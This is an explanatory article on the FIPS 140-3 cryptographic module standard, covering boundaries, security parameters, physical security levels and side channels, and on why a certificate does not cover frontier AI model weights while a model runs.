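# Why frontier model weights fit poorly into FIPS 140-3 cryptographic module certification

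## What FIPS 140-3 certifies and what model weights are

The United States and Canada use Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-3 to certify cryptographic modules, the devices and programs that encrypt data and hold the keys. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued it in 2019 as the successor to versions from 1994 and 2001. US federal agencies must use certified modules to encrypt sensitive but unclassified information. Private companies can choose to adopt the standard.

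Model weights are the numbers that an AI developer obtains by training a model. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the model for most purposes, so developers of frontier models (the most capable of their time) have good reason to encrypt them. A customer or regulator may want independent proof that the encryption is secure. A FIPS 140-3 certificate fits weights poorly, partly because of what it covers, even though it looks like that kind of proof.

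### Modules, from chips to software libraries

A cryptographic module is a set of hardware, software or firmware that performs security functions such as encryption, inside a perimeter that its maker has to define. A module can be as small as the chip in a smart card or an encrypted USB stick. Apricorn (2026) announced in September that one such stick, its Aegis Secure Key 3.0, had passed. A June 2026 list of modules under test, preserved in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026), includes larger hardware, such as Microchip's Adaptec SmartRAID adapters, which plug into a server and manage its disks, and several of Oracle's Acme Packet network appliances.

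A module can consist entirely of software. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), a continually updated website, lists the Go Cryptographic Module under certificate 5581. The module is a library that provides encryption to programs written in Go. It has no case to open or circuit board to probe, so the certificate marks physical security as not applicable.

Some modules are complete products, and others are parts of a product. If a company builds a certified module into its own software without altering it, NIST lets the company use the phrase "FIPS 140-3 Inside" but not call the whole product validated. NIST also gives no assurance that the product uses the module correctly, because the testing covers only the module.

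### Who does what

NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which they announced in July 1995. Before then, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), each government office had to assess encryption products itself, without common requirements, and vendors had to support each assessment separately.

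A vendor goes through the process separately for each module. It gives the module and its documentation to an independent laboratory, which must be accredited through NIST's laboratory accreditation programme. The laboratory tests the module and sends a report to the CMVP, whose reviewers send comments back until both sides agree. The CMVP then validates the module by issuing a numbered certificate and adding it to a public database. The validation applies to a specific version of the module and normally stays active for five years. According to the overview page of NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, there are more than 1,000 active modules and there have been more than 5,000 since the programme began.

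Certification is slow by software standards. OpenSSL, an encryption library used by many internet services, released version 3.5 in April 2025. In *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, Hurst (2026) puts the matching certificate in November 2026, about 19 months later, and notes that vendors still had to package the certified version for their customers. When sec-certs took its snapshot, the SmartRAID adapters had been on the list of modules under test since August 2024, and that list covers only the laboratory's part of the work.

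### How the standard fits together

FIPS 140-3 is formally titled *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (NIST, 2019). Its body is three pages long and mostly refers to other documents. The technical requirements are in ISO/IEC 19790:2012, an international standard, and its companion, ISO/IEC 24759:2017, sets out how laboratories test for them.

The companion breaks the requirements into assertions, each quoted directly from ISO/IEC 19790, that must be true of the module. For each assertion, it lists the evidence the vendor must supply and then the steps the tester must carry out. A laboratory therefore checks a long list of specific statements rather than judging whether the module is secure overall. NIST warns in the standard that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure".

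NIST adjusts the international texts through its own Special Publication 800-140 series. The base document, SP 800-140, changes the tests and the evidence. SP 800-140A and 800-140B modify the rules for documentation and for the security policy, the public document that accompanies each certificate and states the module's boundary, services, keys and rules of use. The remaining four, C to F, replace whole annexes of ISO/IEC 19790. They cover:

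- the algorithms that a module may use (C)
- the ways it may generate and establish keys (D)
- the ways it may authenticate its users (E)
- the tests for attacks that never open the device (F)

This arrangement lets NIST revise its list of approved algorithms without reissuing the standard. Another document, the Implementation Guidance, explains how the requirements apply to particular technologies and usually covers questions about unusual hardware.

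NIST based FIPS 140-3 on an international standard because companies now build, market and use the relevant technology globally, as a commodity, as its Federal Register notice (2019) described. That standard, ISO/IEC 19790, grew out of earlier versions of FIPS 140. One drawback of using the ISO standard is that the requirements are no longer free to read. ISO sells the texts under individual licences, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* page offers only a limited number of copies on request.

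*Exciting News*, from the testing company atsec, announced in 2025 that both international texts have newer editions. NIST's standards page, last updated in November 2025, still lists the 2012 and 2017 editions as the basis for validation, even though FIPS 140-3 says that the latest edition of each text applies. The programme has not treated the switch as automatic. Its management manual of May 2025, published three months after the new ISO/IEC 19790, still describes testing against the old one. The new edition rewords and rearranges many requirements and adds some, but keeps the eleven areas that organise them.

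### Eleven areas and four levels

| Area | What it deals with |
|---|---|
| Cryptographic module specification | What the module consists of, where its boundary runs and how it operates |
| Cryptographic module interfaces | The routes by which data and commands enter and leave |
| Roles, services and authentication | Who may use the module, for what, and how they prove who they are |
| Software/firmware security | Whether the module's code is intact |
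| Operational environment | The operating system on which the module's software runs |
| Physical security | Resistance to people who open or probe the hardware |
| Non-invasive security | Secrets that leak through side effects such as power use or timing |
| Sensitive security parameter management | How keys and related values come into being, move, rest in storage and disappear |
| Self-tests | Checks that the module runs on itself |
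| Life-cycle assurance | Design, development, vendor testing, delivery and instructions |
| Mitigation of other attacks | Defences against attacks that the other areas leave out |

The standard grades modules from Level 1 to Level 4. The government and industry working group that wrote the 1994 version wanted one scheme to cover data ranging from low-value office records to data on which lives depend, and locations ranging from guarded buildings to places with no protection. A buyer is supposed to pick the level that suits the data and the surroundings.

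According to ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), the new edition of ISO/IEC 19790, the cryptographic techniques are identical at all four levels, so a higher level does not mean stronger encryption. Higher levels require more protection around the cryptography, most visibly physical protection. A Level 1 software library can run on an ordinary computer, while a Level 4 device has to detect an intrusion and erase its secrets.

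Each module gets a level for each area that applies to it, and its overall level is the lowest of these. A device that reaches Level 3 in ten areas and Level 2 in the eleventh is therefore Level 2 overall. SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained* also tells buyers that the level in a given area can differ from the overall level. The certificate lists these exceptions, along with areas that do not apply. The Go library is Level 1 overall, with no rating for physical or non-invasive security, while Apricorn's USB stick is Level 3. Both can truthfully advertise FIPS 140-3 validation, so someone who hears only that a company uses "FIPS-validated encryption" cannot tell whether the equipment would withstand physical tampering.

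### Whom it binds

FIPS 140-3 applies to US federal agencies and to modules that "are operated for them under contract". Agencies may instead use modules approved for classified work. Otherwise, NIST treats data under unvalidated encryption as plaintext. Canada's Cyber Centre recommends validated modules to Canadian government departments. The standard is optional for a private company with no government customers.

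An AI developer that sells to an agency is in much the same position as any other software supplier. Keyfactor, which sells certificate management software, lists the relevant controls on its *FIPS 140-3* page. They come from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and cover the use of cryptography, the protection of stored data and authentication to cryptographic modules. Defence suppliers face further contract rules and a certification scheme called CMMC. Allison warns in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* that an outdated module certificate weakens a supplier's evidence in an audit. FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to the CMVP's Historical List on 21 September 2026, according to Ivezic's *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (2026). Agencies may keep those modules in existing systems but should not put them into new ones.

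Most AI developers will probably meet these demands without submitting anything to a laboratory. They can build on an operating system or library that already has a certificate, keep keys in a certified hardware security module (a dedicated device for storing and using keys), or rent both from a cloud provider. These measures protect the customer's data, including the prompts officials type, the documents they upload and the answers they get back. The requirement applies when an agency specifies that information needs cryptographic protection. An agency could specify that for the weights of a model running on its behalf, but FIPS 140-3 has no requirement specific to weights. A developer can therefore fully satisfy a federal contract without holding a certificate that covers how it protects its own model.

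### What model weights are

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers called weights. The program describes the model's architecture, meaning the order of the calculations, and the weights determine what the calculations produce. Training starts with weights that are close to random and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. The developer can then run the model for users, which is called inference. During inference, the computer combines each piece of input with the weights to calculate the next piece of output.

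A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that published a detailed study of how to secure weights, also put frontier models in the range of terabytes and expected them to grow. A key for AES-256, a standard encryption method, is 32 bytes, so the two-terabyte model is more than sixty billion times as large.

RAND focused on weights rather than the rest of an AI system because they combine the results of every expensive part of making a model. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. A thief avoids those expenses and, to run the model, needs only the architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power for inference, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a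 token is a word or part of one). The developer's monitoring and usage limits don't apply to a stolen copy because they work only on the developer's own service. RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which a leading model of its day had already leaked irreversibly.

An organisation that learns of a stolen key can replace it, and the old key is then useless for anything the organisation encrypts afterwards. Model theft is irreversible because replacing the model does not affect the stolen copy, which works as well as it did before. However, two terabytes of weights leaving a network are much easier to notice than a 32-byte key.

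### Stored, in transit and in use

Security engineers distinguish three states of data. Weights are at rest when they sit in files on a disk. They are in transit when they cross a network, for instance from a storage system to the servers that will run the model. They are in use when a processor is calculating with them. For frontier models, that processor is an accelerator, which is a GPU or similar chip that runs AI training and inference.

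A certified module can protect weights in storage and in transit by encrypting the files and the network connection. An intruder who copies the encrypted data can't read the weights without the key. Weights in use are harder to protect because accelerators compute with plaintext (unencrypted) weights. The system has to decrypt them at some point between the disk and the calculation, and for a frontier model it has to do so across many chips.

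A key passes through the same three states, and a good hardware module handles all of them. It stores the key internally, exports it only in encrypted form, if at all, and performs the calculations that need the key inside the module. Users send in data and get back a result without seeing the key. Weights could in principle be handled the same way. RAND observed that most people and programs that use a model don't need to read its weights freely, so developers can place the weights behind interfaces that resist copying. This is the best reason to think the comparison with keys might hold.

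Protecting a key requires only a brief calculation on a small secret to take place inside the module, whereas protecting weights would require the entire model to run there. Whether a scheme built for keys can certify the protection of weights depends first on where the standard allows a module's boundary to be drawn and which of the secrets inside it the standard recognises.

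## The cryptographic boundary and the secrets it protects

Three definitions in ISO/IEC 19790:2012, the text that NIST adopted, largely settle what a certificate can mean for model weights.

A cryptographic module (definition 3.25) is a "set of hardware, software, and/or firmware that implements security functions" and lies within a cryptographic boundary. Security functions are cryptographic operations, such as encrypting a file or signing a message. ISO/IEC's *Test requirements for cryptographic modules* (2017), the manual for laboratories, requires at least one cryptographic service that uses an approved algorithm or process, so a device that does no cryptography can't be a module, however secure it is.

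The cryptographic boundary (3.21) is an "explicitly defined perimeter" around all the module's components. The vendor first defines it in its documents. A USB stick's boundary may follow the outside of the case, while a software library's encloses a set of program files.

A critical security parameter, or CSP (3.18), is security-related information that, if someone discloses or changes it, can compromise a module's security. Examples include secret keys, passwords and PINs. A key remains a CSP even when it is encrypted. The definition doesn't depend on market value, so a file worth a billion dollars isn't a CSP if the module would be just as secure after the file was leaked or altered.

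Compromise (3.13) means the unauthorised disclosure, modification, substitution or use of CSPs, or the unauthorised modification or substitution of public security parameters. Public security parameters are values such as public keys, which anyone may read but nobody should be able to replace with false ones. CSPs and public security parameters are together called sensitive security parameters (SSPs). The definitions of "CSP" and "compromise" are slightly circular because each relies on the other. Neither mentions the data that customers give the module to encrypt.

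The new edition of the standard, ISO/IEC (2025), broadens the definitions of both terms. A compromise now includes the loss of the module's own integrity or availability, and the harms that define a CSP now include unauthorised access, use and substitution. Both definitions still omit customers' data, so the argument about weights would also hold under the new edition. Some details are unsettled, however. The new edition also introduces secure containers and device attestation, and atsec reported from a 2025 conference that Carolyn French had identified parts of the text that need CMVP guidance.

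### Where the vendor draws the boundary

The vendor decides where the boundary goes, starting by choosing one of five module types. A hardware module has a physical perimeter and can contain software, including an operating system. A software module consists only of code, and the computer and operating system that run it are outside the boundary. A firmware module also consists only of code, but its certificate ties it to a particular platform. The two hybrid types combine software or firmware with a separate piece of hardware.

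The choice of module type affects which requirements apply. Hardware and firmware modules must meet the applicable physical security requirements, which are optional for software modules. A vendor could put the same encryption code into a software module that includes no machine or a hardware module that includes an entire machine. ISO/IEC requires the vendor to explain its choice and the tester to check that the components match the type.

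The cryptographic boundary must enclose every security-relevant algorithm, function, process and component, so a vendor cannot omit, for example, the code that generates the module's keys. The tester compares the module with the vendor's list of components and also looks for parts missing from the list.

"Security relevant" here means only relevant within the scope of the standard, so a component does not have to be inside the boundary just because it handles valuable data. Multiplying numbers by secret weights is not cryptography, so on the most natural reading, a vendor may leave an accelerator that does this outside the boundary.

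A boundary can also enclose functions unrelated to security, such as a program that compresses files. If the module uses them in its approved mode (the configuration for approved cryptography), the vendor must list them and show that they don't interfere with that mode. The tester must ask for more information if anything is unclear.

The standard also lets vendors exclude components inside the perimeter from its requirements. The vendor must identify each excluded component and show that it can't undermine the module's secure operation. A cooling fan in a network appliance might qualify. So the laboratory may not have tested every part inside the boundary against every requirement.

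A module's name must also describe what is within the boundary, not some larger product. A vendor that validated only the encryption chip in an AI server could not put the server's name on the certificate.

### What crosses the boundary

Everything that enters or leaves a module has to use a defined interface. The standard separates these by what they carry:

- Data interfaces carry the material that the module works on and the results.
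- Control interfaces carry commands, including calls from other programs and signals from buttons or switches.
- A status interface carries reports about the module, such as an error message.

The separation can be logical, so one USB port may carry all of this traffic if the module keeps the streams apart.

Keys can cross the boundary too, under stricter rules. NIST's *Revised Draft FIPS 140-3* (2009) required CSPs at Level 3 to enter and leave through a trusted channel, separate from other traffic. They also had to be encrypted or divided by a split knowledge procedure, which gives several people one part each. NIST later retired the draft, but it is still a useful guide to the ISO text because, according to atsec, ISO aimed to make its 2012 revision as close as possible to the planned FIPS 140-3.

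### Security parameters and user data

The standard has a long clause on managing SSPs, with separate rules for each stage of a key's life. It has no corresponding clause for user data, meaning the files and messages that customers ask a module to process.

| Stage | A secret key | A customer's file |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | The module must generate or establish it by an approved method | No rule about how the customer creates it |
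| Entry | Special rules for entering SSPs | Enters as ordinary data |
| Storage | Special rules for storing SSPs | No equivalent set of rules |
| Output | Special rules, stricter at higher Levels | Leaves as ordinary data |
| End of life | Zeroisation, which destroys the key beyond recovery | No equivalent duty |

The CMVP maintains the same distinction when it interprets the standard. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, a running list of changes to its guidance, includes a November 2023 clarification that an exception in the rules on authorised roles applied to hashing data and not to hashing SSPs. Hashing, which reduces an input of any size to a short fingerprint, is the same operation in both cases, but the rules depend on what the module is hashing.

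### One file through a module

Suppose a company uses a hardware module to encrypt its payroll file.

1. An administrator logs in to the module with a password, which is a CSP.
2. The company's server sends the payroll file through the data input interface and a command to encrypt it through the control input interface.
3. The module encrypts the file with a key that it keeps in its internal storage.
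4. The ciphertext leaves through the data output interface, and a message confirming success leaves through the status interface. The server saves the ciphertext to disk.
5. On payday, the server sends the ciphertext back with a command to decrypt it. The module uses the same key to recover the file and returns the plaintext to the server.

The certificate gives the company some assurance about this process, because a laboratory has tested the encryption algorithm and checked how the module manages the key. The module also tests itself for faults.

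The standard's requirements no longer apply to the file once the plaintext leaves through the data output interface. The server could then email the file to everyone in the company or save it to an unencrypted disk, and the module would still comply. The server might also have kept the original file after encrypting it, and an intruder could then steal that copy without attacking the module.

The company bought the module to let authorised users get their files back, so returning the plaintext to them is part of its job. But the module can do that job for years without revealing the key to anyone.

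### Who is responsible for the information

NIST never intended certification to cover everything that happens to the information a module protects. In the abstract of FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, NIST described protecting the module as "necessary" to keep that information confidential and intact. Other protections can be necessary too, such as a secure server to receive a payroll file.

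In the current standard, NIST warns that conformance doesn't make a module secure. It makes the module's operator responsible for ensuring that the protection is good enough for the information's owner and that the remaining risk "is acknowledged and accepted". The ISO text has a similar disclaimer that conformance does not establish that a module's security is "sufficient and acceptable to the owner of the information that is being protected".

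NIST warned in its 2009 draft that using a cryptographic module is not enough to make a whole computer system secure. ISO/IEC puts more of the work on information owners in the 2025 edition of its standard. It expects them to assess the risks to their own information, use modules as one part of a wider plan, and follow each module's security policy, which sets out the module's strengths and limitations.

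An AI developer owns the model weights, but a cloud provider may run the modules that hold the keys. The provider can't rely on a certificate to determine what is acceptable to the developer.

FIPS 140-3 offers a general goal for security design: an attack should cost more than the attacker could gain. That goal is hard to meet for frontier weights, given the training costs RAND cited. The standard's examples of attackers are hackers, political activists and economic competitors. A developer worried about a foreign intelligence service will have to judge for itself whether a module is strong enough.

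### The misfit argument

Weights can go through a module in the same way as the payroll file. The developer encrypts them for storage, and a module later decrypts them, or releases a key that lets another system do so. The key is a CSP. Whether the weights have any comparable status depends on this argument:

1. A FIPS 140-3 certificate covers a module and its security parameters.
2. Weights are user data, because their disclosure would not compromise the module.
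3. When a model runs, its weights are outside the module's boundary as plaintext.
4. The certificate therefore does not cover the weights while the model is running.

The text strongly supports the claim about what a certificate covers, because the requirements apply to what is inside the cryptographic boundary and the detailed rules for handling secrets apply to sensitive security parameters (SSPs). The main complication is that a module's physical protection may also benefit other data inside it.

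The definitions don't mention AI models, so calling weights user data is an inference, though a strong one. If an employee published a developer's weights online, the developer would lose exclusive control of its model, but the module's keys would still be secret, its passwords would still work, and it would encrypt the next file as securely as before. If an attacker altered the weights, the model might give different answers, but the module would behave the same. Disclosure of the module's key, by contrast, could expose every file encrypted with it.

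NIST's adopted text defines a cryptographic key as a sequence of symbols that controls a cryptographic transformation, and its examples of such transformations include encryption, decryption and signing. Model weights don't meet this definition. They are a sequence of symbols that controls how a model transforms input into output, but predicting the next word of a sentence isn't a cryptographic operation.

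Some model weights could still be CSPs. If a module used a small neural network to recognise its operator's fingerprint, an attacker who altered the network's weights might make the module accept the wrong person. Those weights would seem to fit the definition of a CSP, because changing them would compromise the module. But they would qualify because of their function in the module, and a frontier language model that answers customers' questions has no such function.

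Whether model weights leave the cryptographic boundary depends on how the system is engineered, so it can't be settled by definition. They leave it when the accelerators are outside the module, as they are when a separate device manages the keys. A vendor could keep the weights inside by drawing the boundary around the accelerators as well, if it could get such a module validated.

This conclusion is only about what the certificate covers. A developer might protect its running models very well by other means, but the certificate would not be evidence of whether it does. Certified encryption is still useful, since a certificate is relevant evidence of how well a module protects the key to the stored weights.

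### If a vendor declares the weights a CSP

A vendor might try to bring weights under the standard by listing them as a CSP in the module's security policy. The standard leaves some room for this, because its definition of a CSP gives keys and passwords only as examples, and the vendor writes the first version of the CSP list.

The FIPS 140-2 tests also had a fairly open category, "other protected information". Under the requirements reproduced in Mozilla's *VE 14*, a vendor had to state what access each service gave to this information, as well as to keys and authentication data. But the category was for security-related information, so it didn't obviously extend to everything a customer wanted to keep private.

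Labeling the weights a CSP wouldn't make them meet the definition. The laboratory or the CMVP could ask how disclosure of the weights would compromise the module, and for an ordinary language model the vendor would have no good answer. Nothing in the pages that set out the standard lets vendors make any valuable file a CSP by declaring it one.

The CMVP has also ruled on how to classify a value used in AES-GCM, a common encryption method. This value, called an initialisation vector, must not repeat under the same key. In September 2025, NIST added a requirement that vendors classify it as a public SSP, and in April 2026 it added the option of classifying it as a CSP. The programme therefore allows a stricter label in at least one case, but for a value that the encryption depends on. None of the guidance changes that NIST announced from July 2023 to November 2026 mentions model weights.

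A vendor would have a somewhat better case for treating weights as CSPs under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. Its *collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* says a CSP can be information whose disclosure compromises either the module or "the security of the information protected by the module". The quoted words, which FIPS 140-3 lacks, seem to help because weights are information that a module protects. But the same definition covers only information used to operate a module as it performs encryption functions, and weights would probably fail that condition.

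A vendor could make the label true by deriving one of the module's keys from the weights. Anyone who obtained the weights could then work out the key, so disclosing them would compromise the module. The rules on approved key generation would probably exclude this design. It would also weaken the module's security, because every system with a copy of the weights would contain what an attacker needs to derive the key.

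If the CMVP accepted the label anyway, the label might achieve little at Level 1, because NIST's 2009 draft stated that a Level 1 module does not protect the CSPs it uses or generates, and relied instead on controls in the module's surroundings. The label would have more effect at Level 3, where the draft's rules on trusted channels and encrypted or split output would apply to the weights. It is hard to see how a module could meet those rules while sending plaintext weights to ordinary accelerators outside the boundary. The vendor would have to either keep the weights in the module, where they could not be used to run the model, or bring the accelerators inside the boundary.

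### If the weights never leave the boundary

The misfit argument only partly applies to a sealed appliance that is validated as a hardware module and runs a small model on a processor inside its own case. The weights arrive encrypted and the appliance decrypts them internally. Afterwards, only prompts and answers cross the boundary, so the weights don't leave as plaintext.

The definitions seem to permit this. In the 2012 text, an approved mode of operation can include services that have no relevance to security. The 2025 ISO/IEC edition gives a banking transaction as an example of an approved process that may combine cryptography with other functions. A vendor could argue that running a model is another such function, provided it showed that the model did not interfere with the cryptography. This argument is an inference from general wording, not evidence that any laboratory has accepted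 such a design.

The appliance's physical security would also help protect the weights. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a guide to FIPS 140-3 for one of the company's chips, describes physical security as protecting "data components and SSPs within the cryptographic boundary". "Data components" could reasonably include weights. Even if it doesn't, the barrier that keeps a thief away from the keys would also protect any weights stored beside them.

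The weights would still not get the same protection as the keys. The 2009 draft describes a Level 3 mechanism that erases "all plaintext CSPs" when someone opens the module's cover or door. Weights are not CSPs, so a module could meet that description by erasing its keys and leaving plaintext weights in memory, though a careful designer would erase both.

The rules on output have a similar gap. If the appliance had a command that let an authorised user export the weights, they would leave as ordinary user data, just as the payroll file did, and the restrictions on CSP output would not apply. The vendor might also have excluded the processor that runs the model from the standard's requirements, if it could show that doing so did not endanger the cryptography.

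A customer relying on the appliance would therefore need to know more than its overall Level. The security policy could identify the excluded components and the services that output data. To find out whether opening the case erases the weights, the customer would probably need the vendor's design documents or a separate test.

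## Tamper evidence and tamper response from Level 1 to Level 4

A module's physical protection can also benefit other data inside it, possibly including model weights. Clause 7.7 of ISO/IEC 19790 covers this protection, which relies on tamper evidence and tamper response. Tamper evidence means visible signs left by an attempt to open or probe a module, such as a torn seal, and it helps only if someone notices it. Tamper response means that the module acts automatically when it detects tampering, usually by erasing its secrets. Tamper evidence starts at Level 2. Tamper response starts at Level 3, but only for modules with covers or doors, and at Level 4 it extends to the module's whole surface.

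### Three physical forms

The standard sorts hardware into three forms. A single-chip module is one integrated circuit, such as the chip in a smart card. A multi-chip embedded module, such as an expansion card in a server, has several connected chips and goes inside a larger product that may not protect it. A multi-chip standalone module, such as a network appliance, has several chips inside its own protected case.

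In the text that NIST adopted, some physical requirements apply to all three forms and others differ by form. This makes sense because an attacker has to remove whatever coating covers a bare chip, while a network appliance usually has a lid to open.

The module's form depends on where the vendor draws the boundary. If the vendor validates only the encryption card in a server, the card is an embedded module, and the server's case does not count toward meeting the requirements. If the vendor draws the boundary around the whole server, the case itself must meet them.

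### What each Level adds

The table below is a simplified version of the one in atsec's *FIPS 140-3 overview* (2019). Each Level adds to the one before.

| Level | Physical barrier | What triggers automatic erasure | Abnormal temperature and voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | Nothing | No requirement |
| 2 | Opaque covering or enclosure that shows tampering | Nothing | No requirement |
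| 3 | Strong enclosure or coating that prevents direct probing | Opening a cover or door | Built-in protection or laboratory testing |
| 4 | Envelope that detects tampering | Penetrating the envelope | Built-in protection, plus defences against induced faults |

Production-grade components are of normal commercial quality, with the usual sealing against moisture and damage. A Level 1 module can have a case that anyone could open with a screwdriver and close again without leaving a trace. That may be acceptable if the module is kept in a locked and guarded room.

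At Level 2, physical tampering must leave evidence. The vendor might put a seal across the joint between two halves of a case, or cover the circuitry in a coating that shows scratches. The covering must also be opaque, so that nobody can study the layout of the components before attacking them.

Cooling makes these requirements harder to meet, especially at higher Levels. Hardware that runs hot, such as accelerators, often needs fans or vents, and every opening gives an attacker a way to look in or insert a tool. NIST's *Implementation Guidance for FIPS PUB 140-2 and the Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2003, updated until October 2023) has a separate item on opacity and probing for Level 2 modules with fans, ventilation holes or slits. The concern at Level 2 is mainly what an attacker can see, so a vendor can fit a baffle, a plate that blocks the view but lets air flow around it.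 At Level 3 the openings must also keep out probes, and a bent wire can get around a simple baffle.

Level 3 requires a barrier that is difficult to get through. The barrier can be a strong enclosure or potting, a hard material such as epoxy that encases the circuitry. Removing either one should be likely to wreck the module. If the enclosure has a removable cover or a door, opening it must also trigger zeroisation.

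The rule about covers and doors is older than FIPS 140-3. NIST's *Implementation Guidance for FIPS PUB 140-1 and the Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2002) already had an item on zeroisation circuitry for removable covers and doors on embedded and standalone modules. Buyers can easily miss that the rule applies only to covers and doors. A solid block of epoxy has neither, so it can reach Level 3 without any circuit that erases secrets when someone attacks it. A switch under the lid of a metal case won't detect a drill coming through the side.

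Level 4 closes this gap for multi-chip modules by requiring an envelope that detects tampering from any direction and makes the module erase its secrets immediately. A vendor can build one from a mesh of fine conductive lines around the electronics.

The standard has separate requirements for the erasure itself. *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020), the NIST document that adjusts the laboratories' tests, requires modules at every Level to provide a way to zeroise all unprotected SSPs. At Level 1, this can be a procedure the operator carries out. From Level 2 upwards, the module must perform the erasure itself, for example by overwriting the memory with zeros or random data, but an operator may still have to give the command. So "supports zeroisation" in a product brochure doesn't mean the product responds to tampering.

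### Testing seals, coatings and envelopes

Testers have to do much of the physical security testing by hand. NIST's *Test Evidence Workstream*, part of a project to automate validation, excluded physical security because of the nature of the tests. NIST's example was testing whether someone can remove a tamper-resistant sticker without leaving evidence, and the obvious way to check that is to try removing one.

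At Levels 3 and 4, each seal must also be uniquely identified, which atsec's *FIPS 140-3 vs 140-2* (2024) lists as a change from the previous standard. Otherwise, an attacker could replace a seal with an identical new one. The identifier helps only if the owner has recorded it and checks the seal against that record.

Schaffer requires the laboratory to verify the hardness of strong enclosures, coatings and potting at both ends of the temperature range the vendor intends for operating, storing and distributing the module. A coating that resists a blade at room temperature might soften in a hot lorry or turn brittle in an unheated warehouse. The vendor must also explain why the hardness suits the design. The standard defines hardness as relative resistance to denting, scratching or bending and doesn't specify a value on a hardness scale, so the laboratory must use some judgement.

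To test a Level 4 envelope, a laboratory looks for a way through it that doesn't trigger the tamper response. NIST's 2002 guidance also had a separate item on this testing. In the international technical specification TS 30104, ISO/IEC (2015) surveys physical attacks on different types of hardware and gives guidance on designing and testing protection. The attacks range from simple ones that need little skill to complex ones that need trained people and considerable resources. A Level 4 result is more informative if the laboratory tried the more complex attacks.

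Schaffer calls for the laboratory to describe its test method along with the results, because a yes or no "does not provide sufficient assurance". In September 2025, NIST added guidance on when vendors can reuse physical test evidence, which helps companies that sell several products in the same case.

To test zeroisation, the tester checks which secrets are in the module, gives the command to erase them, and then tries to use each one in cryptographic operations. The tester also has to verify that the erasure finishes before an attacker could compromise the secrets, though Schaffer sets no limit in seconds.

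### Temperature, voltage and induced faults

An attacker can also interfere with a module without breaking into it. Lowering the supply voltage might make a security check fail, and chilling a memory chip can make it hold its contents longer after losing power. The standard gives vendors two ways to deal with such conditions.

Environmental failure protection (EFP) circuits in the module continuously measure temperature and voltage. If either leaves the normal range, they shut the module down or immediately zeroise its unprotected SSPs.

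In environmental failure testing (EFT), a laboratory tester exposes the module to extremes of temperature and voltage. The module passes if it keeps working normally, shuts down or zeroises its plaintext SSPs. The test provides evidence about the design, but the module doesn't need sensors to detect the same conditions at a customer's site.

A Level 3 vendor can choose either environmental failure protection (EFP) or environmental failure testing (EFT), and can choose differently for temperature and voltage. Level 4 requires EFP. Under Schaffer's requirements, shutting down is an acceptable response to abnormal conditions even at Level 4, so a module can pass this part of the standard with its secrets still in memory. The public security policy must state the normal range and whether the module shuts down or erases its secrets, so customers can check.

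Level 4 also requires protection against fault induction, the deliberate disturbance of hardware to change how it behaves. The text NIST adopted mentions brief voltage changes, radiation, lasers and interference with the clock signal that keeps a chip's operations in step. A well-timed dip in voltage might make a processor skip the instruction that rejects a wrong password.

On 20 November 2026, NIST added item 7.4.A, "Environmental Testing", to its Implementation Guidance. Its number places it under clause 7.7.4 of ISO/IEC 19790, which covers environmental failure protection (EFP) and environmental failure testing (EFT). Vendors preparing hardware for Level 3 or Level 4 will need to read the item alongside the 2020 test requirements.

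NIST has also begun to apply environmental testing to key generation. In April 2026 it strongly recommended that vendors evaluate physical noise sources, which supply randomness for keys, under multiple operating conditions, and it will require this after 31 December 2026. If a noise source became predictable in the cold, an attacker might be able to guess the keys generated from it without touching the case.

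### Side channels

Someone with measuring equipment may be able to learn a key while the module works normally. In differential power analysis, for example, an attacker records small variations in the module's power consumption and uses statistics to work out which key would produce them. Electromagnetic signals and the time operations take can also reveal secrets. The standard calls these non-invasive attacks, and NIST described the new requirements on them as the only major change in FIPS 140-3.

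According to atsec, vendors document their defences and how well those defences work at Levels 1 and 2, while laboratories test them at Levels 3 and 4. ISO/IEC 17825 (2016) specifies the measurements for those tests. Testers use the inputs and outputs available at the module's boundary, so a pass doesn't show what an attacker could measure after opening the case.

A module can nevertheless reach Level 3 overall with no rating for non-invasive security. The nShield 5s, a hardware security module (HSM), did so, and Entrust's *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026) lists that area as "not applicable". How strict the requirements are depends on NIST's replacement for Annex F, which lists the attacks, so a buyer worried about side channels should check the rating for this area.

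### A Level 3 module: the nShield 5s

The nShield 5s is a multi-chip embedded module, a card that plugs into a server and performs encryption, digital signing and key management. Entrust also puts the card inside a network appliance, the nShield 5c, but the module is still only the card.

Hard, opaque epoxy encases the card's electronics. The cryptographic boundary follows the outer edge of the epoxy on both sides of the circuit board, along with a metal heat sink. Heat can leave through the metal, so the card does not need vents. Entrust excludes no components inside the boundary from the standard's requirements.

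The epoxy is both the barrier and the tamper evidence. Entrust tells customers to inspect it for damage on arrival, because the card ships by ordinary carrier, and every month after that. An attacker who started the day after an inspection could have several weeks before anyone noticed.

The card's environmental failure protection (EFP) shuts it down below 2°C or above 95°C, and when its supply voltage falls below 8 volts or rises above 14.5 volts. The hardness tests on the epoxy covered 0°C to 95°C.

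None of these four conditions makes the card erase its secrets. Entrust's table of zeroisation methods lists only a factory reset, which an operator has to start and which overwrites all unprotected SSPs with zeros. The lack of tamper-triggered erasure is consistent with Level 3 because the epoxy has no cover or door to open. The card's defence against drilling is that the drill will probably destroy the chips and will certainly leave a hole as evidence.

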